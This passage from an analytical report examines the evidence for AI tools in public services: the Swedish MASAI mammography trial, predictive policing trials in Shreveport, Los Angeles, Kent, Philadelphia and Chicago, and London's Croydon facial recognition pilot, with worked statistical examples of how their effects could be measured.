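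The trial only narrowly supported the finding of "no worse". If the AI group had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82, the upper limit would have been about 1.21, according to a standard approximation that reproduces the published interval, and the trial would have failed its test. The increase in cancers found at screening is a stronger reason for confidence. Its 95% interval runs from 9% to 51%, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and a method that finds clearly more cancers at screening is unlikely to be missing many more.

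Interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous, with 43 of the more aggressive subtypes compared with 59 in the other group. Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive, and with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

### The extra cancers

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. This gives 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% for the AI group, against 73.8% for the comparison group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the comparison group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, so it matters what kinds of cancers those were.

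Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have contained about the same number of cancers. Doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group, counting cancers found at screening and between rounds. Some of the difference of 65 may be due to chance. The rest would be cancers that, under double reading, would have been diagnosed at the next round or later, or never. Screening is meant to find dangerous cancers early, but it can also find cancers that would never have caused harm. This is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes healthy women to cancer treatment.

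The details reported by Hernström and colleagues are mostly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, meaning they had grown into surrounding tissue. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not yet spread this way and may never do so. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, and the low-grade ones, which are most likely to be harmless, did not increase. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. An expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes these features as signs of real benefit, but overdiagnosed cancers would usually have them too.

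MASAI's results are much better than those of an older generation of detection software, but the older software gives some reason for caution. Lång and colleagues describe a study in which it raised detection of in situ cancers by 34% but did not increase detection of invasive ones. It also increased false positives, and researchers eventually concluded that its use in screening was not justified.

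The next screening round would help settle the question. If the AI brought diagnoses forward, the women in its group should have fewer cancers at that round, especially advanced ones, but MASAI covers only one round. Radiologists may also use the software differently as they gain experience. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that practice and growing trust in the software may explain the difference. Over several years, radiologists could also come to rely on it too much.

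The trial also did not measure deaths, which would take longer and require far more women. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* reports no direct evidence that AI in screening improves survival.

The results also come from one version of one product, used on one make of mammography machine by mostly experienced radiologists who recalled only about 2% of women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how researchers who ran Google's mammography software at 12 British health service sites had to reset its threshold because the live data differed from the data they had tested it on. The Swedish researchers are keeping the trial's mammograms so that they can run later versions of the software on them and compare the scores with known outcomes. This will show whether a new version is as accurate as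 the old one, but not how radiologists would respond to it.

### What made the trial possible

Double reading was already the rule in Sweden, so the researchers had an obvious standard to compare the software with. It also meant that women in the comparison group gave up nothing by taking part, which probably helps explain why the ethics authority waived written consent and almost nobody opted out.

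The outcomes were also already recorded in Sweden's regional cancer registry, which lists diagnoses whether or not screening led to them. The researchers linked the registry to the trial without asking participants to return. A breast cancer diagnosis is based on a tissue sample, so there was much less room for the disputes over definitions that complicate studies of sepsis alerts.

The trial ran inside one organised programme. Women attended four sites, but 16 radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read all the scans, and one image archive handled the randomisation. The Swedish Cancer Society, a charity, and public bodies paid for the trial but had no part in its design or analysis. ScreenPoint gave technical support.

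The reason for buying the software may best explain why it was tested. A sepsis alert adds a warning to existing care, so a hospital can easily assume that it does no harm. Transpara was going to remove the second reader from more than nine scans in ten, which made both the saving and the danger obvious, so somebody had to show that it was safe. But the trial took almost five years from enrolling the first woman to the final result, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions had already started using AI in screening by then.

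### Denmark's before-and-after comparison

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, introduced the same version of Transpara on 18 November 2021, seven months after MASAI began. Vejborg (2026), who heads the region's screening programme, reports in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* that purchase and installation took three months. The main aim was to cut radiologists' workload without lowering quality. The region already had some evidence from a simulation on 114,421 old scans, in which a mix of software and radiologists had a sensitivity of 69.7%, compared with 70.8% for radiologists alone, and produced a quarter fewer false positives. The simulation couldn't show how radiologists would react to the software's scores, because the radiologists who read those scans never saw them.

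The region switched to AI on a single date, so there was no concurrent comparison group. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues instead compared 60,751 women screened in the year or so before the switch with 58,246 screened in the 11 months after. Radiologists' readings fell by 33.5%. Cancer detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82% of women screened, and recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46%.

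The fall in recalls depends heavily on the baseline. Vejborg gives a recall rate of 2.5% for the previous screening round, from 2018 to 2020. Recalls were unusually high in the year before the AI was introduced, so a fall of a fifth from that year only returned them to their earlier level.

The rise in detection may be partly due to longer gaps between screenings. The typical time since a woman's last screening grew from 845 days to 993, which gave tumours about five more months to grow. Vejborg compared women with similar gaps and found higher detection with AI in all three groups, though the difference was clear in only one. The longer gap therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But women who return unusually early or late may differ from the rest, and the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in those two years.

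That study didn't follow women for long enough to count interval cancers properly. In a later before-and-after study of 270,974 women by Lauritzen and others, the "interval cancer ratio" fell from 30.3% to 26.7%. This ratio is interval cancers as a share of all cancers, so it falls when screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Detection at screening rose from 6.5 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women. These figures imply about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women both before and after AI was introduced.

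Denmark therefore has reliable figures for how many readings it saved and how many women it recalled. Radiologists also found 14 cancers among 53,438 low-risk scans, each of which was still read by one radiologist. But the Danish data don't show how many cancers the AI caused radiologists to find or miss. MASAI is somewhat reassuring because it used the same software, but the Danish rules for sorting scans were different and the region has since moved to version 2.1.0. Denmark's national quality database records the same indicators across the country, so a difference-in-differences study might give a better estimate by comparing the Capital Region with any regions that were not yet using AI.

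In the United States, some clinics sell the AI reading to patients as an extra. Comparing women who buy it with those who don't gives a biased estimate of its effect. *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024), a release from RSNA, the American radiologists' society, describes a study of 747,604 women in which the cancer detection rate was 43% higher among those who signed up. The researchers, led by staff of the company DeepHealth, attributed 21 percentage points of this increase to the AI programme and 22 to women at higher risk being more likely to pay. They want randomised trials to remove that bias.

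## Software that predicts where crime will happen

Around 2010, American police departments began using software to forecast crime. Researchers have tested it in several randomised trials, which is more than most hospitals have done with their sepsis alerts. But these trials were far smaller than Sweden's mammography trial, and some did not compare the software with the maps police already used.

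Most of this software forecasts the places where crime is likely. After a burglary, the risk of another one nearby rises for a while. The law professor Andrew Ferguson gives two explanations in *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the US National Academies' proceedings of a 2024 workshop: the same burglars come back, or whatever made the first building vulnerable attracts other burglars. The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, and adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to this pattern. According to R Street, an American think tank, it became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States.

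Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), describe a model of this kind. It divides a city into boxes 150 metres across and estimates the crime rate in each box at time t as

rate(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

μ is the box's background rate, which the software estimates from the past year's crimes. The sum covers each earlier crime in the box, and tᵢ is when it happened. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how fast the extra risk fades. If θ were 0.2 and ω were 0.1 per day, a car theft today would add 0.02 crimes a day to the box's expected rate, and that addition would halve about every week. The software ranks the boxes each morning, and officers get a map of the top 20.

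Other software ranks people. Chicago's police used an algorithm to list the residents it rated most likely to become murder victims.

### What the software has to beat

A forecast helps prevent crime only if it picks out places with more crime than the ones police would have chosen anyway, officers go there, and their presence stops crimes that would otherwise have happened. Patrols can reduce crime even when the forecast adds nothing to what officers already knew.

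The figures that encouraged departments to buy the software did not separate these steps. In 2013 Atlanta's police tried PredPol in two zones of the city. R Street reports that crime fell by 8% in one and 9% in the other while rising in the zones without the software, and that the department then extended it to the whole city. Other departments reported similar falls, as some forces have since done for facial recognition. Atlanta's comparison with its other zones is better than a before-and-after comparison alone, but with only two zones using the software, ordinary fluctuations in crime could produce such a gap. It is also unclear from the figures how much of the fall was due to the software and how much to the patrols. Extending PredPol citywide removed the comparison group that might have resolved these questions.

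Police can find high-crime places without a forecasting model by plotting past crimes on a map. Sending extra officers to the densest clusters is called hot-spot policing. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019) reviewed 65 studies of it, 27 of them randomised, in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*. Of the 78 tests in those studies, 62 reported noteworthy falls in crime or disorder. The average effect was small but statistically significant, and it was smaller in the randomised studies. Crime was more likely to fall on nearby streets than to move to them.

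The comparison places in those studies had routine policing. Most American departments had already moved beyond that: Braga and colleagues cite a 2008 survey in which nearly nine in ten of 176 departments used hot-spot policing against violent crime. For such a department, the counterfactual is a patrol sent out with an ordinary map. The fall in crime from patrols that follow a forecast then has two parts:

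total fall = fall from extra patrols at ordinary hot spots + further fall from choosing the places by software

Suppose a district has 100 burglaries a month with routine policing, 92 with extra patrols at ordinary hot spots, and 91 when the same patrols follow the software. If the department compares the software with routine policing, it will report a 9% fall, although the software accounts for only one of the nine burglaries prevented. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a fall of one burglary takes about 81 times as much data as detecting a fall of nine.

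Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist who has run trials of police patrols, told the National Academies workshop, "The comparison point is not no policing." He was defending forecasting against critics who judge it by an ideal standard, but his point also applies to vendors who compare their software with no extra patrols.

### Shreveport: forecasts against ordinary maps

A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, which the research organisation RAND evaluated in a 2014 report, made the right comparison. For seven months in 2012, three randomly chosen police districts used forecasts and three others used ordinary maps of recent property crimes. Officers in both groups worked overtime on operations against burglary and theft.

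The department built its own model, which estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each 400-foot cell over the next month. The maps showed cells in orange if the chance was 40% to 60% and in red if it was higher. Police staff reported that more than half of later property crimes happened in the flagged cells.

Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district in districts with the forecasts and about 24 in those without them, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 crimes had a standard error of about 54, so the software's true effect could have been zero, or a rise or fall several times as large. RAND estimated the trial's statistical power at between 0.1 and 0.3 and calculated that it could reliably detect only a fall in crime of about 30% or more. Hot-spot policing itself has only small effects, so it was unrealistic to expect better maps to reduce crime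 by a further 30%.

The districts also carried out the plan poorly. Commanders were supposed to agree on tactics at monthly meetings, but these never took place. In two districts under one command, dedicated teams stopped people for minor offences and asked residents about recent burglaries. In the third, officers concentrated on drugs and truancy and broke off to answer ordinary calls. Overtime across the three districts dropped from about 1,200 hours a month in the first three months to about 400 in the last four, as officers fell ill, went on leave or lost interest.

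Over the first four months, property crime in the two districts under one command fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts. The forecasts and the officers' effort may not explain this fall, because it continued through September and October, after patrol hours there had dropped by more than half, and then reversed. RAND also found that gaps as large had opened between the two groups several times in the previous five years, when neither had forecasts.

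The forecast itself may have added little. The flagged cells hardly changed from month to month, and evaluators riding in patrol cars heard officers say they already knew where the hot spots were. Those officers thought the benefit came from talking to residents and collecting information, which they could have done with either map.

### Los Angeles and Kent: forecasts against analysts

Mohler and colleagues tested their aftershock model against police crime analysts. In Kent, in south-east England, the software and an analyst each picked 20 boxes per shift in two areas, Maidstone and Sevenoaks, and officers received neither set. The researchers ran a similar test in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, checking each method on days when officers were using the other method's map. They also applied a much simpler method to the same periods, choosing the boxes with the most crimes in the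 past seven days.

| Share of crimes inside the chosen boxes (Mohler and colleagues) | Share of land in the boxes | Software | Analyst | Seven-day count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 0.11% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Sevenoaks | 0.12% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Los Angeles Southwest | 1.32% | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The software's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts' boxes. This is good evidence of a better forecast, and the software also saved the analysts time (three to four hours a day in Kent). But the analysts were a weak standard, since none of them did significantly better than the seven-day count, and the one in Southwest did slightly worse.

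The software may have done better than the analysts largely because it used a year of crime records, whereas the Los Angeles analysts concentrated on the past week. In Southwest, 62% of the software's boxes were still on its map 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analyst's. That suggests the software was mostly marking long-standing hot spots, which a plain map of the past year's crimes would also show. The trials did not include such a map, though Mohler and colleagues cite earlier work on past homicides in which statistical models outperformed maps of long-standing hot spots.

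The Kent trial cannot show any effect on crime, because no patrols followed the forecasts. R Street nevertheless says the software reduced crime in trials with both forces. Only Los Angeles had a field trial. It ran in three divisions for 124, 152 and 234 test days, over partly overlapping periods between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers in each division received either the software's map or the analyst's, chosen at random each day. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They visited the boxes on the map whenever they had time to spare.

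This design has strengths, since the same officers worked the same streets under both conditions. But Mohler and colleagues got the trial's best-known result, a 7.4% fall in crime, by fitting a line relating each day's crimes across a division to the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not by comparing the two kinds of day. On days with the software's map, every 1,000 minutes went with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4% of the 58 the line predicts with no patrols in the boxes.

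The 7.4% therefore includes the whole effect of the officers' presence. On days with the analyst's map, the line sloped down about half as steeply, and its slope was not significantly different from zero or from the slope on days with the software's map. The two slopes differ by about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.7, calculated from the published standard errors.

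The time officers spent in the boxes was also not randomly assigned. They went when they were free, and on days with more crime they had more calls to answer. The line could therefore slope downwards even if the patrols prevented nothing. The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. In Southwest's silent test, only 4.7% of crimes happened inside the software's boxes, so even patrols that prevented all of them would have cut the division's crime by less than the estimated 7.4%. The rest of the reduction would have to come from fewer crimes outside the boxes. Hot-spot research makes some spillover plausible, but the estimate would require a lot of it.

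The trial assigned the maps at random, so a simpler comparison is the average number of crimes a day under each map. The Foothill division averaged 5.6 with either map, while North Hollywood averaged 8.7 with the software's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. Southwest's published counts leave out some shifts, so they can't be compared in the same way. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, although a trial of this size could also miss a real difference of a few per cent.

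Two of the seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The authors disclose the PredPol connections in their acknowledgements. A financial stake is a good reason for researchers without one to repeat the trial, though it does not make the results wrong.

### Philadelphia: what a patrol car adds

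*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested what police should do with a crime forecast. It randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard at roll call which places the software, HunchLab, had picked for that day's shift. In the second, a marked police car also patrolled those places for eight hours a day, and in the third an unmarked car did so. The fourth group, used for comparison, had neither the software nor a dedicated car.

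Over three months in the summer of 2015, districts with marked cars had 31% less property crime in and around the chosen places than the comparison districts. The 95% interval runs from 73% lower to 78% higher (p = 0.208), so the result is compatible with no effect or with a rise. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that the reduction amounted to three crimes in three patrolled cells over three months. Unmarked cars made no apparent difference. A second phase dealt with violent crime, which was 24% higher in the districts with marked cars than in the comparison districts. That difference was also well within the range of chance.

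The forecast areas were too small for the researchers to reach a clearer answer. HunchLab picked three cells per district, each 500 feet across, or little more than a city block. Even after the researchers added the neighbouring cells, they counted only 68 property crimes in these areas across the five comparison districts during the first phase. A forecast for a smaller area is more useful to an officer deciding where to park, but it leaves evaluators fewer crimes to count.

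If the 31% is real, it came from a dedicated police car, and a car that followed an ordinary crime map might have done as well. The group that heard the forecasts at roll call is a closer test of the software, because it had no extra car. Property crime there was 11% higher than in the comparison districts, but the interval was again very wide.

Ratcliffe and colleagues say that evaluating the software was not their main aim, and the experiment's rules made its predictions less accurate. HunchLab had to choose three cells in every district each day, including districts with hardly any crime. It also varied its choices slightly at random, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same places was boring.

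### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's Strategic Subjects List made predictions about people who had arrest records. For each person, the first version counted the murder victims who had previously been arrested with that person or with one of that person's fellow arrestees. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list and asked district commanders to intervene.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, three RAND researchers who had also studied Shreveport, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). They could not run a randomised trial because the police would not allow people to be put on the list at random. But police staff had reviewed the names by hand and picked people district by district, which left some residents with high scores off the list. The researchers drew a comparison group from 17,754 unlisted people with links to murder victims, giving more weight to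 those who most resembled the people on the list. The listed group still had a higher average risk score (269 against 209), so the researchers adjusted for that as well.

Over the next year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely than the matched comparison group to become victims of a shooting or murder. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but that figure is based on nine arrested people from the list and five from the comparison group. The arrests are also hard to interpret, because an arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the suspect did. The police told the researchers that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, so the list may have helped them solve shootings without affecting how many took place.

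The forecast identified only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year, so even complete protection for everyone on the list would have prevented less than 1% of the killings. Commanders also received almost no guidance on what to do with the list. The researchers observed 48 presentations by commanders at police performance meetings, and more than two-thirds did not mention it. Officers mostly just contacted listed people more often.

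Murders in the city did fall by about four a month around the time the list appeared. To find out whether the list was responsible, Saunders and colleagues repeated the analysis with false start dates. With a start date of February 2013, before the list existed, they found a fall of more than six a month. Every false date back to October 2012 also gave a larger fall than the true date. The decline had therefore begun before the list. A police department with a few years of monthly records can run the same check on its own before-and-after figures.

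The list's developers later reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a newer version of the algorithm were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a far better forecast, but it does not show that listing anyone prevented a shooting.

### Where forecasting stands now

At the National Academies workshop, Youngsub Lee of University College London presented a review of 161 studies of place-based forecasting. Only six fell into its two strongest categories, which were for randomised field tests, and only three of those addressed whether crime had moved elsewhere. The other 155 tested forecasts against old records, which measures only accuracy. Of the six, one relied partly on officers' opinions about local places and another concerned traffic crashes, so not all of them tested forecasting software as police departments bought it.

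Lee concluded that predictive policing can reduce crime, but that the evidence is not yet strong enough to offset concerns such as the over-policing of poor neighbourhoods. The proceedings record the views of individual speakers and make no joint finding. Their main message on effectiveness is that predictive policing needs both accurate predictions and a well-run police response. Lee called for randomised trials that specify what officers should do. Such trials would also need a comparison group whose officers do the same things at ordinary hot spots, because otherwise they would again measure the effect of the patrols rather than the predictions.

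Several departments have stopped using the early products. Chicago ended its list in 2019, after the city's inspector general criticised its unreliable scores and poor staff training. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020. According to R Street, the police department's inspector general had found too little data to show that the software reduced crime, even though the department had hosted a randomised trial less than a decade earlier.

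PredPol's owners renamed it Geolitica. In 2023 an analysis of about 23,600 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched a reported crime. But crimes are rare in boxes this small. In the silent test in Los Angeles, the software was twice as accurate as the analyst and still predicted only about one crime per hundred boxes. A low match rate would count against the software if an ordinary map did better in the same city.

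Since February 2025 the European Union has banned systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals, but the ban does not cover forecasts of places. R Street reports that stand-alone forecasting products have largely receded in the United States. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, took over Geolitica's customers and now includes prediction in a wider set of police products. A department that receives forecasts as part of a larger package may have no clear start date for their use, and without one it cannot make even a before-and-after comparison.

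## Live facial recognition in Croydon

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, piloted fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. The software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When it finds a match, it alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. The pilot had a clear start date, and the force published a before-and-after comparison of crime.

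The force had previously run the software from vans. For the pilot it put 15 cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at the two ends of the high street, according to *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026), from the local news site Inside Croydon. Staff watched the pictures remotely and switched the cameras on only when officers were on the street. They drew up a new watchlist no more than 24 hours before each operation and deleted it afterwards.

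The Metropolitan Police announced the results in May 2026, in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Officers carried out 24 operations and made 173 arrests. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras must have run for about 100 hours, or 2% of the six-month pilot. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, and the software gave one false alert. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year before, and offences of violence against women and girls were 21% lower.

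In January the Metropolitan Police promised to evaluate the pilot's effectiveness and said it had no plans to extend the pilot (*100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*). In June it announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year and a wider roll-out across London from 2027. The evaluation does not appear to have come out by early December, and the force's announcements do not describe its design.

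### What the arrests show

The number of arrests measures police activity. To find out what the cameras added, the force would need to know how many of the 173 people it would have caught without them, and how much later. One of them was a man wanted for a rape in Croydon in November. Detectives were presumably already looking for him and might have found him within weeks. Another was a woman who had missed a court date over an assault in 2004, and the police had failed to find her for more than 20 years.

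The rate of one arrest every 35 minutes also leaves out how many officers each operation needed and how many arrests they would have made on other duties. The force says the fixed cameras more than halved the average time to locate a wanted person, but that is a comparison with its camera vans.

Of the 249 people arrested in Croydon through live facial recognition between the start of 2024 and January 2026, the police had charged or cautioned 193. Inside Croydon concluded that the cameras had failed to identify a criminal in almost a quarter of cases. That is probably too harsh, since a person recalled to prison needs no new charge and some cases may have been undecided. But even charges against all 249 would show only that the arrests were justified, and the police might have made them without the cameras. The single false alert is good evidence of accuracy, though it does not measure how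 many people on the watchlists walked past unnoticed.

The cameras probably made the most difference to the 37 arrests for breaching conditions set by a court. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* describes a case from February 2026 in which an alert led officers to check a registered sex offender's phone. They found that he was in contact with a child under 16 and had indecent images of children. Victims and witnesses seldom report breaches like this, so without the alert the police might not have discovered it for a long time.

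The force can reasonably argue that such arrests are worth making whatever happens to the crime rate. A rape and a minor theft each add one offence to a crime total, so the cameras could prevent several terrible crimes without visibly changing it. Victims also have an interest in seeing suspects brought to court, even if those suspects would never have offended again.

The police scanned about 2,700 faces for every arrest. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that the technology treats every passer-by as a suspect. The High Court ruled in April 2026 that the force's policy complies with human rights law. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports that the government plans a law to ensure that police use of the technology "can be justified". How much scanning is justified depends partly on how many of the arrests would have happened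 without it.

### The 10.5% fall

The force has cited a fall in crime as well as the arrests. In January it said that the pilot had "helped drive down" crime by 12% in Fairfield, the ward around the high street. The May announcement said only that crime fell during the pilot. IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London*, from an engineering institution, nevertheless reports that the technology "led to" the fall. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) points out that the force gave no evidence directly linking the fall in violence against women and girls to the cameras.

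The size of the fall is also uncertain. If the January and May figures cover the same area, crime in the last three months of the pilot must have been about 9% lower than a year earlier. Crime Radar's *Crime in Fairfield* (2025) and its 2026 edition, which use police open data, show a much smaller fall.

| Incidents recorded in Fairfield (Crime Radar) | Incidents | Same month a year before | Change |
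|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (before the pilot) | 1,261 | 1,315 | −4.1% |
| October 2025 | 1,210 | 1,351 | −10.4% |
| January 2026 | 1,162 | 1,196 | −2.8% |
| February 2026 | 1,067 | 1,121 | −4.8% |
| March 2026 | 1,268 | 1,263 | +0.4% |

From January to March the fall was 2.3%. These counts include anti-social behaviour, which official crime totals mostly leave out, and the force may have drawn the area's boundary differently. But leaving out anti-social behaviour hardly changes the result for March, when the count was 977, against 981 a year before. Shoplifting, which a local superintendent had said in January was falling, was 138 in both years. The force's announcement gives neither the counts nor the boundary behind the 10.5%, so nobody outside the force can reproduce that figure.

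### Other reasons crime might have fallen

Recorded offences also fell across London, by 3% in the year to March 2026, according to the Greater London Authority. Croydon Council's *Crime reduced by 4.1% in Croydon through strong partnerships* reports a similar fall for the borough and credits cooperation between the council, the police and other services. In Fairfield itself, recorded crime was already lower in September, before the cameras were running, than it had been a year earlier. So perhaps three or four percentage points of the 10.5% fall would have happened without the cameras.

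Two nearby areas did worse than Fairfield, which counts in the cameras' favour. Crime Radar's *Crime in Thornton Heath* (2026) reports 8.4% more incidents in March 2026 than a year before, and its *Crime in South Croydon* (2026) reports 37.2% more. If Fairfield would have had a similar rise without the cameras, its flat figure for March is a success. But a single month is weak evidence, and the rise in South Croydon in February was only 4.6%.

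Another possible reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low figure to be followed by one closer to the average. A place's crime count depends on its underlying crime rate and on luck. Places with the highest counts in a given year have usually had bad luck as well as a high rate, and the bad luck tends not to last. If counts vary equally widely in both years and have a correlation of r from one year to the next, then

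expected next count = average + r × (this count − average)

Suppose similar town centres average 800 crimes in six months, the correlation (r) between one year's count and the next is 0.8, and the police choose a town centre with 1,000. Its expected count for the same six months of the next year is 800 + 0.8 × 200 = 960, a fall of 4% even without cameras.

The force chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot. But a busy town centre probably has a lot of crime every year, which would put r close to 1 and make this effect small. Incidents in Fairfield were 5.3% higher in March 2025 than in March 2024, which hints slightly at a high baseline. The force could check this by publishing several years of monthly counts.

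Extra policing may also have contributed, because specialist officers and neighbourhood teams were on the street throughout every operation, and hot-spot patrols can reduce crime by themselves.

The baseline also included some facial recognition, because police vans using it had often visited the high street over the previous two years. The force was therefore at least partly comparing fixed cameras with vans. If the vans had already reduced crime, the comparison would understate the technology's total effect.

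It is still hard to see how 100 hours of operations could have cut crime this much. Leaving out anti-social behaviour, Fairfield had about 5,500 crimes during the pilot, according to Crime Radar and Local Democracy's *Fairfield* (2026). A fall of 10.5% to that level would mean about 650 fewer crimes, or nearly four for every arrest, all within the ward and six months. Jailing a prolific shoplifter might prevent far more than four crimes, but arresting a woman for missing a court date in 2004 probably would not. The cameras may also have deterred people who were never arrested, especially if they did not realise the cameras were usually off.

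Some offenders may have responded to the cameras by committing crimes elsewhere, which is known as displacement. Anyone who knows where the cameras are can avoid the high street. Displacement could explain the rise in South Croydon, but so could many other things, and studies of hot-spot policing have more often found that crime falls on nearby streets too.

Displacement can also mislead an evaluator who uses a neighbouring area for comparison. If 20 crimes move from the pilot area to the comparison area, the pilot area's count falls by 20 and the comparison area's rises by 20. The evaluator would report a reduction of 40 crimes, although the cameras had prevented none. A better design would use comparison areas further away and count crime on the surrounding streets separately.

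### A difference-in-differences example

A comparison area would deal with the city-wide trend, though one pilot site would still give an uncertain answer. Suppose, with invented counts, that crime in the pilot area falls from 1,000 to 895, the same 10.5% as in Croydon, while crime in a similar area without cameras falls from 1,000 to 940. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(895 − 1,000) − (940 − 1,000) = −105 + 60 = −45

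The cameras now get credit for 45 fewer crimes instead of 105. To judge how much of this could be chance, assume that crimes happen independently of one another. The variance of each count is then roughly equal to the count itself, and the standard error of the estimate is

√(1,000 + 895 + 1,000 + 940) ≈ 62

The 95% interval runs from 166 fewer crimes to 76 more, so the estimate cannot be told from zero.

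Fairfield has more crime than the example, which would make the estimate more precise relative to its size. But crimes are not independent, because one burglar may commit ten burglaries in a month. In South Croydon, incidents rose from 250 in March 2025 to 343 in March 2026, a rise nearly four times the standard error expected if crimes were independent. The true uncertainty in the example is therefore greater than 62.

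Comparing the pilot area with the average of ten similar areas instead of one would reduce the standard error only from 62 to about 46, because the noise in the pilot area's own counts would remain. To detect a fall of 45 crimes with 80% power, the police would need about 15 areas of this size with cameras and 15 without, and more if crimes cluster.

### What the London extension would allow

The effect of live facial recognition will be difficult to measure in the West End. As of November 2026, fixed cameras were due there in December, according to Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026). *London's mayor says falling crime shows the city is safe* (Lawless, 2026) reports that neighbourhood crime, which includes phone theft, pickpocketing and burglary, had already fallen by more than a third in the surrounding borough of Westminster in the year to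 June. Government Business' *Neighbourhood crime down in London* adds that the police had doubled the number of officers on patrol in the West End and that phone thefts had halved. If crime keeps falling after the cameras arrive, a before-and-after comparison will count any continuing effect of the extra officers as an effect of the cameras, while a rise in crime may make the cameras look worse than they are.

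The force also plans to move the cameras as new hotspots emerge. That may be a sensible way to find wanted people, but it makes regression to the mean more likely to distort the results. When crime has just jumped in a place, it will probably fall back somewhat whether or not the police move cameras there.

The roll-out from 2027 offers a much better opportunity to measure the cameras' effect. The force intends to work with councils to identify more high-crime areas. It could list 30 suitable sites, spaced well apart, and draw lots to decide which 15 get cameras first. The other 15 would serve as the comparison group for a year and then get cameras too. Regression to the mean and the city-wide trend would, on average, affect both groups equally. To separate the effect of the cameras from that of the patrols, the police would have to send similar teams to the sites still waiting for cameras.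 Much of the record-keeping is already in place. Kaya Comer-Schwartz, London's deputy mayor for policing, noted in a letter in April 2026 that the force publishes the location, alerts and arrests for each deployment.

A smaller trial could measure the effect on arrests. At one site, the force could decide at random whether to switch the cameras on for each operation, sending the same number of officers with the same kind of watchlist either way. The Croydon operations averaged about seven arrests each. If officers working without the cameras averaged three, 24 operations, half with the cameras on, would probably be enough to detect the difference. This trial would be a poor measure of the effect on crime, because somebody arrested on a day with cameras may still be in custody on a day without them.

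## Time saved by writing assistants in the civil service and the police

Time savings should be easier to measure than crime prevention. Office staff write every day, so a tool that speeds them up should make a difference within weeks, and their software already logs much of what they do. But when British government departments tried an AI writing assistant in 2024, they mostly asked users how much time it had saved them.

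The assistant was Microsoft 365 Copilot, a chatbot built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It drafts emails and documents, summarises meetings and searches the user's files. In the same year an American police department tested a tool that drafts crime reports, but the department timed the reports as well as asking officers what they thought. About half of the officers who used the tool believed it saved them time, while the records showed no significant saving.

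### Twenty-six minutes a day

A cross-government trial in Britain gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies from the end of September to the end of December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year, and that 82% of users would not want to go back to working without Copilot. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the results as evidence of a significant boost to productivity, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*.

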